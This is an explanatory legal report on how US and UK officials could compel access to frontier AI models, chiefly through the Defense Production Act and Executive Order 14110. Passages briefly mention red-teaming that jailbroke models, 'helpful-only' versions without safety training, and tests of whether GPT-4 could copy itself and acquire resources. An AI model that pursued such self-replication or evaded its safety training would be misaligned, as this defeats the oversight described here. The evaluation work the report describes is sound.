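# Legal powers the US and UK governments could use to obtain access to frontier AI models before late 2023

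## What officials needed from AI developers in 2023, and what the law let them demand

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In 2023 a few private companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, built such models, and each decided for itself when to release a model and who could examine it first. Officials in Washington and London feared that a model might help someone commit serious harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and some of them wanted to test the models themselves. No statute in either country plainly gave them that right. They could ask the companies for access, or they could try general powers that legislators had written for other purposes: the US Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct and question industry for national defense, the investigative powers of the Federal Trade Commission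 (FTC), or UK competition law, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The model had finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the seven months before release, the company and more than 50 outside experts it had chosen tested the model for dangers. No US or UK law required OpenAI to tell a government that the model existed, hand over the test results or let officials try it.

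Legislators did not close that gap in 2023. In the US, an agency that would license and pre-approve AI systems, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, was still only an idea in late October (Lenhart, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI*, 2023). Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) described three rival plans for comprehensive regulation in Congress. None became law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had still not enacted broad regulatory authority over AI by June 2025.

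In its white paper of 29 March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government chose not to introduce new legislation at first. Existing regulators would instead apply five principles that had no statutory force. The paper also discussed foundation models, the term UK bodies preferred for large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. It noted that researchers disagreed about how these models worked, what risks they posed and even what they could do. Ministers proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy, such as AI-related biosecurity risks. Without legislation, that team would have no new power to require information from developers.

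### Kinds of access, and one question about pathogens

"Access" to a model can mean different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates model access, which is the ability to run and test a model, from information about the model and from the time a tester gets. If an official in 2023 wanted to know whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen, the quality of the answer would depend on what the developer provided.

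An official with access only to the public product would have to wait for its release, when anyone else could use the model too. Even then, its answers might be misleading. OpenAI published responses from an early version of GPT-4 alongside responses from the launch version. Asked about making a dangerous chemical at home, the early version produced harmful content and the launch version refused. A refusal does not show whether the model cannot answer or has only been trained not to. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how many questions a customer may send can also leave a tester with too few answers to draw statistical conclusions.

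Written information would let the official start before release. A developer can describe what went into the training data, which topics it filtered out, and what safeguards the finished product has. The official might learn that the company had removed much of the literature on dangerous biology, or had never considered doing so. This helps the official decide what to test but does not establish what the model can do.

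Internal test results come closer to an answer. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* summarises tests in which OpenAI had specialists try the model on tasks relevant to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The model shortened their research compared with ordinary search engines, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. The specialists could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and its longer answers were more often inaccurate. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon but could help a non-expert find scattered public information faster.

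Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a longer exercise on biology alone, involving more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts over six months. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The experts found that the company's models produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most of the areas they studied but frequently in some. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

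An official with the full results would have known a good deal, but the developers had chosen the testers and written the summaries. OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts had probably influenced how they probed the model. Anthropic considered its detailed findings too sensitive to publish, although Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said the company had already briefed some US officials. Outside specialists also took part. Casagrande (2023) said in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* that his firm had begun biosecurity work with leading developers in February 2023. No public authority had sent these specialists, who worked with the developers' cooperation.

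Pre-deployment access would let officials run a model before its public release and ask it their own questions. They would normally do this through an interface, with the model still on the developer's computers. Specialists call this black-box access because testers see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. Government scientists could draw on knowledge of pathogens that a company lacks, and could repeat a question many times to see how often the model gave a dangerous answer.

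The reliability of a test can depend on which version of the model the tester receives. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, several early versions of GPT-4 so that its staff could test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. They found it ineffective at this, but they could not train the model further and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both further training and the final version. An official who had tested the same early versions for help with pathogens would have had the same reason to doubt the results.

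With a version that has no safety training, which researchers call "helpful-only", an official can tell whether a model is unable to answer or has been trained to refuse. The difference matters because users find ways around refusals. Anthropic's biosecurity experts used a special interface without the public service's monitoring and enforcement tools, but they still had to learn how to "jailbreak" the model, which means getting it to answer despite its training.

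A tester can go further by fine-tuning the model, which means training it on extra material the tester chooses, such as specialist biology texts, and then looking for abilities that ordinary questions did not reveal. For the pathogen question, this gives a better estimate of the worst case, which matters most if customers will be able to adapt the model or a thief might steal it.

The strongest form of access is possession of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds them can run the model without the developer, alter it freely and examine its internal workings, and the developer can neither watch the tests nor cut them off. Officials who held the weights would also have to protect them from theft by hostile governments. They could get most of the scientific benefit without holding the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can offer even deep inspection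 through a controlled interface or on their own premises. For the pathogen question, then, the main advantage of holding the weights over other kinds of extensive access is independence from the company.

How much testers can do depends on how long they have access. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, according to the same paper. Anthropic advised in 2023 that experts need more than 100 hours with a model in a single field. Access that begins a few days before a launch may therefore count as early but still be too short to answer the pathogen question.

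### A power to get information is not a power to run the model

For an official looking for a legal power, the important distinction is between obtaining existing information about a model, such as internal test results, and running the model through an interface. Governments have long had legal means of obtaining descriptions, reports and test results, whether they are in a company's files or known only to its employees. An official who wants to run the model is seeking the answer to a question that nobody has yet put to it, from a system that only the company operates.

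A power to obtain information lets officials require a company to answer questions or hand over records. It does not clearly let them make the company open an account for a government tester, prepare a version of the model without safety training, or assign engineers to keep the system running. Government lawyers could argue that weights are files and therefore records. The company could answer that a power to collect evidence about a business does not extend to taking its main product. The argument about files would not help an official who only wanted to use the model through an interface, because an interface is a service, not a record.

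Agencies could still learn about a model's behaviour indirectly, by using their powers to demand information. An agency could demand every result the developer had on biological risk, along with the methods and the names of the people who ran the tests. But it would get no results if the developer had never tested whether the model could help with pathogens, and unreliable ones if the testing had been poor. When the US government did compel developers to cooperate, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, it asked for information, including the results of red teaming.

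The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* is the most systematic survey of the US powers. Its short answer to whether the government could track and license advanced AI under existing law is "no". But a complete licensing system goes much further than access to one model, so that answer leaves open how far a narrower demand could go.

### How a compulsory demand works

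Compulsory process is the legal term for a binding demand for documents, answers or testimony. In the US it follows a fairly regular course, which the Department of Justice described in a report to Congress on administrative subpoenas. Agencies issue these subpoenas without first going to a judge. The department counted about 335 separate powers to issue them in the early 2000s.

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute, and can use them only for the purposes Congress had in mind. Some statutes give powers to the President, who usually delegates them to an agency head by executive order. In some agencies a single official can issue a demand, while others require a vote or several approvals.

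The agency then sends its demand. It does not need to show probable cause, the standard for a search warrant, because it may be using the demand to find out whether there is anything to pursue. The company's lawyers usually negotiate next. They may ask for more time, a narrower set of documents or protection for trade secrets, and many demands are settled at this stage.

If talks fail, the company can ask for the demand to be modified or quashed (cancelled), or it can refuse and wait for the agency to go to court. Judges apply lenient tests to the agency's demand. Under *United States v. Morton Salt*, a Supreme Court case, the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. Under *United States v. Powell*, the agency must also have a legitimate purpose, not already have the information, and have followed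 its own procedures. A company that alleges bad faith must show that the agency as a whole acted in bad faith, which is hard to do.

An AI developer's most promising objection is probably that a demand fails the first *Morton Salt* condition. A consumer protection agency that asked about pathogens would have to show how the question relates to consumer protection, and a competition authority would have to show how it relates to competition. Once an agency has done so, the company has much weaker grounds to object.

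In the US, only a court can enforce the demand. Some agencies may apply to a federal district court directly, while others must go through the Attorney General. A few of the statutes specify no means of enforcement. The court orders the company to explain why it should not have to comply, and orders compliance if it rejects the explanation. The company can appeal immediately, but if it loses and still refuses, the court can punish it for contempt. In some fields, a UK regulator such as the CMA can itself fine a company that ignores a formal request, and the company must appeal if it wants to contest the fine.

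A demand for information does not prevent a developer from releasing its model while the demand is pending, and a dispute that went to appeal could easily last longer than the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

Four questions therefore decide what a given power was worth to an official in 2023:

1. Who may use it, and on what trigger? Some powers need a suspected breach of the law, others only a link to national defense or to an industry under study.
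2. What can the official demand? The answer may stop at existing documents, extend to new written answers or, on a bold reading, include the model itself.
3. How long does it take? The test is whether anything useful arrives before the model's release.
4. What happens if the company refuses? A fine or a contempt ruling gives a demand its force, although a company may prefer a fine to disclosure.

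Officials could ask developers for access voluntarily, without relying on a statute or going to court, as the UK did in June 2023. They could also ask for things that no information power clearly covered, including a trial of an unreleased model. But voluntary arrangements leave developers free to take part on their own terms, as Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) observe in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*.

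### Timeline, March to October 2023

- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **15 March:** The UK's Spring Budget promises an expert taskforce on foundation models.
- **29 March:** The UK government publishes its white paper, with no new AI legislation planned at first.
- **4 May:** The CMA opens a review of foundation models.
- **12 June:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces that three developers will give the UK ["early or priority access"](Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*) to models.
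- **13 July:** News reports reveal that the FTC is investigating OpenAI and has sent it a demand for information.
- **21 July:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including security testing before release.
- **25 July:** Amodei tells the Senate subcommittee that legislation could make such testing mandatory.
- **18 September:** The CMA publishes its first report on foundation models.
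- **30 October:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.

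## Requiring developers to report under the Defense Production Act

The *Defense Production Act of 1950* gave the President powers over industry during the Korean War, and later Congresses renewed and widened them. Most of the Act concerns the supply of goods and services. Title I, for example, lets the government put its own orders ahead of those of a company's other customers. Section 705, however, lets the government require companies to provide information, and the White House relied on it in October 2023 when it ordered AI developers to report on their most powerful models.

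### What section 705 allows

The section lets the President obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can demand reports, order a company to keep records, inspect its books, premises or property, and take sworn testimony. He does not need to suspect a breach of the law or declare an emergency. The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act, although the section leaves that judgement to the President. In 2003 Congress made clear that the power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

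The Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and "any directly related activity". Homeland security includes efforts to prevent terrorist attacks within the United States, and the Act's statement of policy calls for using its powers to make the country less vulnerable to them. An official could therefore cite the Act's own wording to justify asking whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen.

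The power to require reports covers written answers, but it may not let the President make a company run a new test of its model. A government lawyer could turn to the power to inspect property, arguing that a model is a company's property and that inspecting it means running it. The section's own enforcement clause counts against this reading, since it mentions only court orders to testify or produce documents. Section 706 gives the argument some support, because it allows the government to seek a court order enforcing any provision of the Act. But when the Commerce Department later proposed a reporting rule for AI developers, it asked only for answers to questions and claimed no right to run their models.

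President Obama delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department and other agencies in Executive Order 13603 of March 2012. The department then delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. Officials in early 2023 could therefore have sent questions to an AI developer without a new statute or executive order.

Under the Act, officials may not disclose information obtained from a company if the company requests confidential treatment or the government considers the information confidential, unless they determine that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company can also supply certified copies instead of original documents, or agree a statement of their contents with the government. A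 developer worried about circulating its findings on pathogens might have tried to negotiate such a statement.

The same maximum penalties apply to anyone who wilfully refuses to comply. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, so the main deterrents are prison for individuals and punishment for contempt of court. Section 707 protects companies from liability for damages that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

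### From the first request to the certified reply

BIS uses the power mainly for what it calls industrial base surveys. It published its procedure in the Federal Register (2015), as part 702 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A survey normally runs as follows:

1. Another agency, such as the Defense Department or NASA, asks BIS to study an industry or a technology.
2. BIS staff settle the scope and purpose of the survey and check that both fall within the Act. They also check that the questions do not duplicate adequate data BIS can already get from another authoritative source.
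3. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, reviews the questions under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The government cannot penalise a company for ignoring a survey that lacks a valid control number from that office.
4. BIS and the requesting agency choose the recipients. They look for anyone likely to hold relevant information, including non-profit organisations, universities and suppliers several steps removed from the product.
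5. BIS sends each recipient a letter that explains the study and sets a deadline, together with an electronic questionnaire.
6. The company answers in the detail requested. BIS treats totals as inadequate if it asked for specific figures, and a non-disclosure agreement with a customer does not excuse silence.
7. An official of the company certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of that person's knowledge.
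8. BIS reviews the reply and can return an incomplete one with a new deadline.

A company can ask for more time, but extensions generally last no more than two weeks, and the original deadline applies until BIS agrees to move it. BIS may exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States or one that has been in business for less than a year. The exemption for young companies could matter in a field with many new firms. If a company does not respond, BIS can issue a subpoena, which the government can enforce in court.

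The Commerce Department has run such studies since the mid-1980s. The questionnaires typically cover suppliers, customers, employment, finances, and research and development. In 2015 BIS described them as "one-time exercises" to assess a particular industry or technology. According to the Institute for Law & AI, two assessments came close to the subject of frontier AI. One, completed in February 2022, examined the supply chains behind US information and communications technology. The other covered the artificial intelligence sector itself in 1994, so the department had an almost 30-year-old precedent for treating AI as an industry relevant to defense.

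### What a survey could have asked in early 2023

BIS could have surveyed the leading developers in January 2023, when OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 but had not released it. It could have asked each company which models it had trained or planned to train, how much computing power they needed, who held the weights and how the company guarded them. It could also have asked which defense contractors used the models and how reliable the models were, and requested any tests of whether a model helped with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI would have had to disclose that GPT-4 existed and describe the tests its outside specialists had run.

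BIS would have needed to connect these questions to the ability of US industry to support the national defense. That connection is easy to make for questions about computing power, security and reliability, because the armed forces and their suppliers might come to depend on the models. To ask about pathogens, BIS would also have needed to argue that the defense industry must prepare for terrorists who misuse AI. BIS made that argument in 2024, and nothing in the statute would have prevented it from doing so a year earlier.

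No survey of this kind from early 2023 has come to light, probably because BIS acts on requests from other agencies, which usually want to know whether an industry can supply what they need. An agency would have had to recognise that section 705 could also be used to find out what danger a commercial product might pose to the public. The administration was also pursuing voluntary cooperation, which led to the July commitments at the White House.

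Officials publicly explained what they wanted from a reporting duty more clearly than why they chose this statute. According to Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) described the executive order as codifying the July commitments. At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked for new legal tools for BIS. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's critical *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) took her to be suggesting that the department had turned to the Act because Congress had not provided such tools. This reading is plausible, since Section 705 was already in force, BIS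 already had a procedure for using it, and the government could use it without accusing a company of anything.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days from 30 October 2023 to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. The order defined these as broadly trained, widely applicable models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was making it much easier for a non-expert to create a biological weapon. A model counted even if the developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting such abilities.

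The companies had to report three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis". The first was their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and possessed the weights, and how the companies secured them. The third was the results of red teaming and any steps they had taken to reduce the dangers it revealed. Until the government issued guidance on red teaming, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

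The order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department replaced them. A developer had to report a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, or basic calculations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. The owner of a computing cluster had to report it if the cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and its machines had fast enough connections.

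To see what the main threshold means, take a cluster that runs at exactly 10²⁰ operations per second. The number of operations in a training run is the cluster's speed multiplied by the share of its capacity in use and by the time in seconds. At full capacity, the cluster would reach the threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs do not use a cluster's full theoretical capacity. At 40 percent of capacity, the same cluster would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach the threshold. A developer training for 90 days at full capacity on a cluster one tenth as fast would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Neither that run nor that cluster would have met the numerical thresholds. Training a model on biological data would reach the lower threshold for such models in less than 17 minutes on the faster cluster at full capacity.

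BIS said in September 2024 that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computing power than the main threshold. GPT-4 almost certainly fell below it. If the same rule had existed in 2022, OpenAI could probably have trained and released GPT-4, the most capable model of early 2023, without reporting it. The threshold was better suited to monitoring the next generation of models.

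As is usual for an information power, the order did not expressly require new tests, give officials access to models or delay releases. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) described the order as requiring companies to share test results before making models public, but the reporting section set no deadline linked to release.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

At a Hoover Institution event at Stanford in January 2024, Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government about models trained with large amounts of computing power and about their safety tests, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the kind of models the order described. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris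 Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) said that agencies had used the Act to "compel developers" to report vital information, especially safety test results.

The survey went out 88 days after the President signed the order. If the companies had 30 days to answer, the period BIS later proposed for its questions, the whole process would have taken about four months. A similar process could have fitted into the seven months before GPT-4's release, but officials would have had to start by the middle of November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They would also have had to know which companies to ask.

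The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later called the January exercise a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and wanted to replace it with a permanent system. The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, would have required developers to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. They would also have had to report large computing clusters. BIS would then have asked them about training, security, test results and any other risks to national security.

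A company would have had 30 days to answer those questions, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to answer requests for clarification. A company with no further activity to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. A developer that planned in April to start a large training run in September, for example, would have had to tell BIS by 15 April, five months before the run began. Officials could have used the time to decide what to ask about the model, and perhaps to negotiate voluntary access to it.

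BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that they would together spend 5,000 hours a year on their reports. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological data.

The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as a proposal that the government had not finalised (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

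The quarterly reports never began, so the only information the reporting duty is known to have produced is what companies supplied in response to the January 2024 survey. BIS said in the proposed rule that it had used the survey to collect information under the order, but it did not say how many companies had replied or what they had disclosed. Because of the confidentiality rule, outsiders are unlikely to learn whether any of the answers changed an official's view of a model.

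The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 in place. The Act was then due to expire in September 2025, but section 705 extends the information power for two years after the Act expires. A later administration could therefore have sent another survey. According to the Congressional Research Service, the cybersecurity provisions of Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 instead expand voluntary oversight of advanced models without licensing or mandatory clearance.

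### The legal dispute

Opponents began to question the order's legal basis within weeks. At a U.S. House hearing, one speaker objected that the order made companies hand over sensitive test results and asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" Mehra (2025) develops this objection most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*. She accepts that section 705 gives the President broad discretion, but stresses that he may use it only to enforce or administer the Act. She argues that the Act exists to secure supplies of critical goods and that AI was not in short supply. She cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court required a clear connection between a presidential order and the purposes of the statute behind it.

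The text of the Act answers much of this. Section 705 expressly covers studies of industry's ability to support the national defense, and it does not require a shortage. Congress did refer to shortfalls in Title III, which deals with subsidies and loans, so it could have written a similar condition into section 705. In the proposed rule, BIS also explained why the defense industry needed the information. It said manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, so the government had to know whether suitable models would be available, whether they might fail dangerously, and whether an enemy could tamper with them. Raimondo told Congress more briefly that modern defense depends on technologies such as AI, semiconductors and drones as well as "tanks and missiles".

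The connection is weaker for some questions than for others. Information about a model's reliability helps the Pentagon decide whether to buy it. Information about whether a model helps terrorists make a weapon mainly concerns public safety, although BIS argued that the defense industry would have to counter the threat. The Act's references to homeland security and terrorism support this argument. Mehra's criticism is stronger against the order's wider aims, such as preventing discrimination and labelling AI-generated content, but section 4.2 itself referred to national defense and critical infrastructure. She also accepts that courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Her objection would therefore have narrowed the questions BIS could ask, but section 705 would still have applied to AI developers.

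Section 705 does not require a war or emergency. The Act's statement of policy directs agencies to assess industrial capacity "under both peacetime and emergency conditions", and its definition of the domestic industrial base also mentions peacetime. Other critics nevertheless argued that the government could use the Act only in wartime or an emergency. Representative Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that the country was not at war and that the companies concerned had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. The Institute for Law & AI regards both this argument and the production argument as legally dubious.

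The institute took the difference between a survey and a permanent reporting duty more seriously. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas the order required information indefinitely. A company making this objection could cite BIS's own description of surveys as one-time exercises. The government could reply that the section lets it "require such reports" without limiting their number, and that the policy statement says agencies should "continuously assess" the industrial base. The government has the stronger argument on the wording, but a judge might still have hesitated over a use with so little precedent. The objection applied less to the January 2024 survey because BIS had sent a single questionnaire, much as it had in other industries.

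Critics could also quote President George H. W. Bush, who wrote when signing a renewal of the Act in October 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial base data would "intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of business owners and workers (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He told agencies to seek the data voluntarily and not to use subpoenas without his specific approval. His instruction covered only section 722, a new part of the Act, and Bush (1992) went on to say that agencies could still use section 705 to support other programs. He chose to limit how the power was used without denying that it existed. Congress's 2003 amendment on industry studies further weakens the remark as a guide to the law, but the remark is still good evidence that compulsory surveys in peacetime have long made even some presidents uneasy.

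Mehra also makes a constitutional argument based on the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts look for clear permission from Congress before they let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political importance. She suggests that the cost of preparing disclosures and the delays to new products might be large enough to trigger the doctrine. But BIS estimates a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if divided among 15 companies, which is a small burden for firms able to afford training runs of this size. A rule that stopped companies from releasing their models would be more vulnerable to the doctrine.

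Some Republicans thought the order was already moving toward a system of government approval. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that it "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios. Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that the department did not see the Act as an approval process. Section 4.2 gave officials no power to withhold permission for a release, which supports his view.

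No court ruled on any of these arguments. The Institute for Law & AI knew of no lawsuit when it wrote its survey in 2024, and the revocation in January 2025 ended the reporting duty.

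## Ordering a developer to hand over the model itself

Officials could have used Section 705 to get a developer's test results in 2023, but probably not to run the model. Title I of the Defense Production Act goes further by letting the government require companies to supply goods and services. Officials are not known to have tried using it on an AI developer that year. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, and lawyers had to determine how a law written with factories in mind would apply to an AI model. The wording they examined was already in force in 2023.

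### The powers in Title I

The main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), lets the President do three things to promote the national defense. He can make a company perform a government contract before its other work. He can make a company accept such a contract if he finds it capable of doing the job. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate.

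Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses the priority power, including to buy software and IT services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used it to make companies produce masks and ventilators on a government timetable.

Officials have much less experience with allocation. During the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian producers. Rozenshtein also counts as allocation the pandemic measures that redirected vaccines, test kits and medical supplies to domestic use, but the Institute for Law & AI says no administration has used the power since the end of the Cold War. Neither describes the government allocating access to software. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed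 Forces, who described the broad wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

Before using the Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for such controls. The requirement would therefore probably not apply to an order for time with a single model.

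### How a rated order works

Agencies use Title I mainly through rated orders, which are purchases that a company must put ahead of its other customers. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that ran the 2024 AI survey, administers the regulations. An order goes through these steps:

1. The Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security determines that a program promotes the national defense.
2. An authorised agency sends the company an order with a delivery date and a rating, either DO or the higher DX.
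3. The company accepts or rejects the order in writing, normally within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order.
4. If it accepts, it fills the order before any unrated work. DX orders come before DO orders.
5. If it refuses, it must explain why. The government can then press the point through BIS or in court.

The regulation on acceptance, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, gives a company several grounds for refusing. Three of them matter for AI models:

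- The buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company does not supply the item or perform the service.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the previous two years.

The Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order despite these grounds. A company that wilfully disobeys a valid order risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expects a developer to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

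### Buying access that the company already sells

Access to a product already on the market would have been the easiest thing to order in 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, it put software developers who wanted API access on a waiting list. A rated order could have moved a government tester to the front of the list. OpenAI would have had little reason to object, since it was already selling the service.

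The tester would have received the same model as any other customer, after release and with its safety training in place. OpenAI's terms could also have restricted the tests, because its usage policies at the time barred weapons development and military uses, and a company can reject a rated order from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms. An official who wanted to test GPT-4 by asking for help with a pathogen would have needed OpenAI's consent, a persuasive argument that the policies did not bar testing for dangers, or a direction from the Commerce Department.

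### Ordering an unreleased model for testing

Pre-deployment access would have been more useful but harder to compel. If the government had sent OpenAI a DO order on 3 January 2023 for a month of testing on GPT-4, which was finished but not yet public, OpenAI would have had until about 25 January to reply, seven weeks before it released the model. In theory, this would have been faster than a section 705 survey and left enough time for the testing.

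OpenAI could have answered that it did not supply GPT-4 to anyone, and it might also have relied on the exception for items a company makes for its own use. The government could have pointed to the 50 or more outside experts who had already tried the model, and to Microsoft, whose Bing search engine was running on a version of GPT-4 by February. Those examples help the government's case but don't settle it, because neither shows that OpenAI offered unreleased models to customers in general. The experts worked at OpenAI's invitation, and Microsoft was its main investor and commercial partner.

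If the Commerce Department had overridden the refusal, the dispute would have been about the statute rather than the regulation. The statute refers to anyone the President finds capable of performing the contract, and OpenAI could have opened an account for a government scientist. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they can force companies to accept contracts for products those companies do not normally make. Baker thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and that it did not.

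In March 2020 President Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to accept government contracts for ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer and did not challenge the order in court, so the episode is weak evidence of how a judge would rule if a company resisted.

The government would also have had to connect the test to national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security. The Institute for Law & AI cites official guidance that allows agencies to use Title I to prepare for terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics. An order to test one model for help with biological weapons fits that guidance reasonably well. A standing order that every developer submit every new model would have been harder to defend, because the government would have been using a procurement power to run an inspection system.

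That difference also matters under the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress. A month of government-funded testing at one company would hardly count as a major question, but compulsory testing across the industry might, especially if companies had to delay releases until officials had finished.

An administration could also have sought access indirectly. The Institute for Law & AI says the government might, in theory, use Title I to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing requirements, or to order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models. Officials could have made pre-deployment access one of those requirements. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and considers it unlikely. It notes that during the pandemic, agencies used the priority power to speed up production, not to regulate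 or prevent it.

### Ordering a different version of the model

Some tests require a version of the model that the developer hasn't released. Officials might want a "helpful-only" version, which has had no safety training, or one that the developer has trained further on specialist biology texts. Rozenshtein considers a similar demand, that a developer retrain its model to remove safeguards, and finds that the government would have a weaker legal case for this than for demanding an existing product.

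The main difficulty is that a retrained model looks like a new product, so Baker's objection applies more strongly here. The government could respond that retraining is a service, because the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this argument, particularly given the major questions doctrine.

He compares the problem with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Defense Production Act would be a firmer basis because it expressly allows compulsion, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company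 build something that conflicts with the purpose of its product.

A developer could also raise a free speech objection under the First Amendment. If a company's decisions about training are editorial choices, an order to remove safeguards might force it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that selecting content by algorithm can be protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes. The objection would be weaker if the order covered only a confidential test version, because the public would never see its answers.

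The "new product" objection also depends on what the developer already has. OpenAI already had an early version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, so it did not need to retrain the model to produce one. An order for that version would have been similar to an order for any other unreleased model, because OpenAI possessed it but did not sell it. The government's case under Title I would have been weakest for an order to train the model further on biology texts, because that would have required new work by the company's engineers.

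### The threat to Anthropic in February 2026

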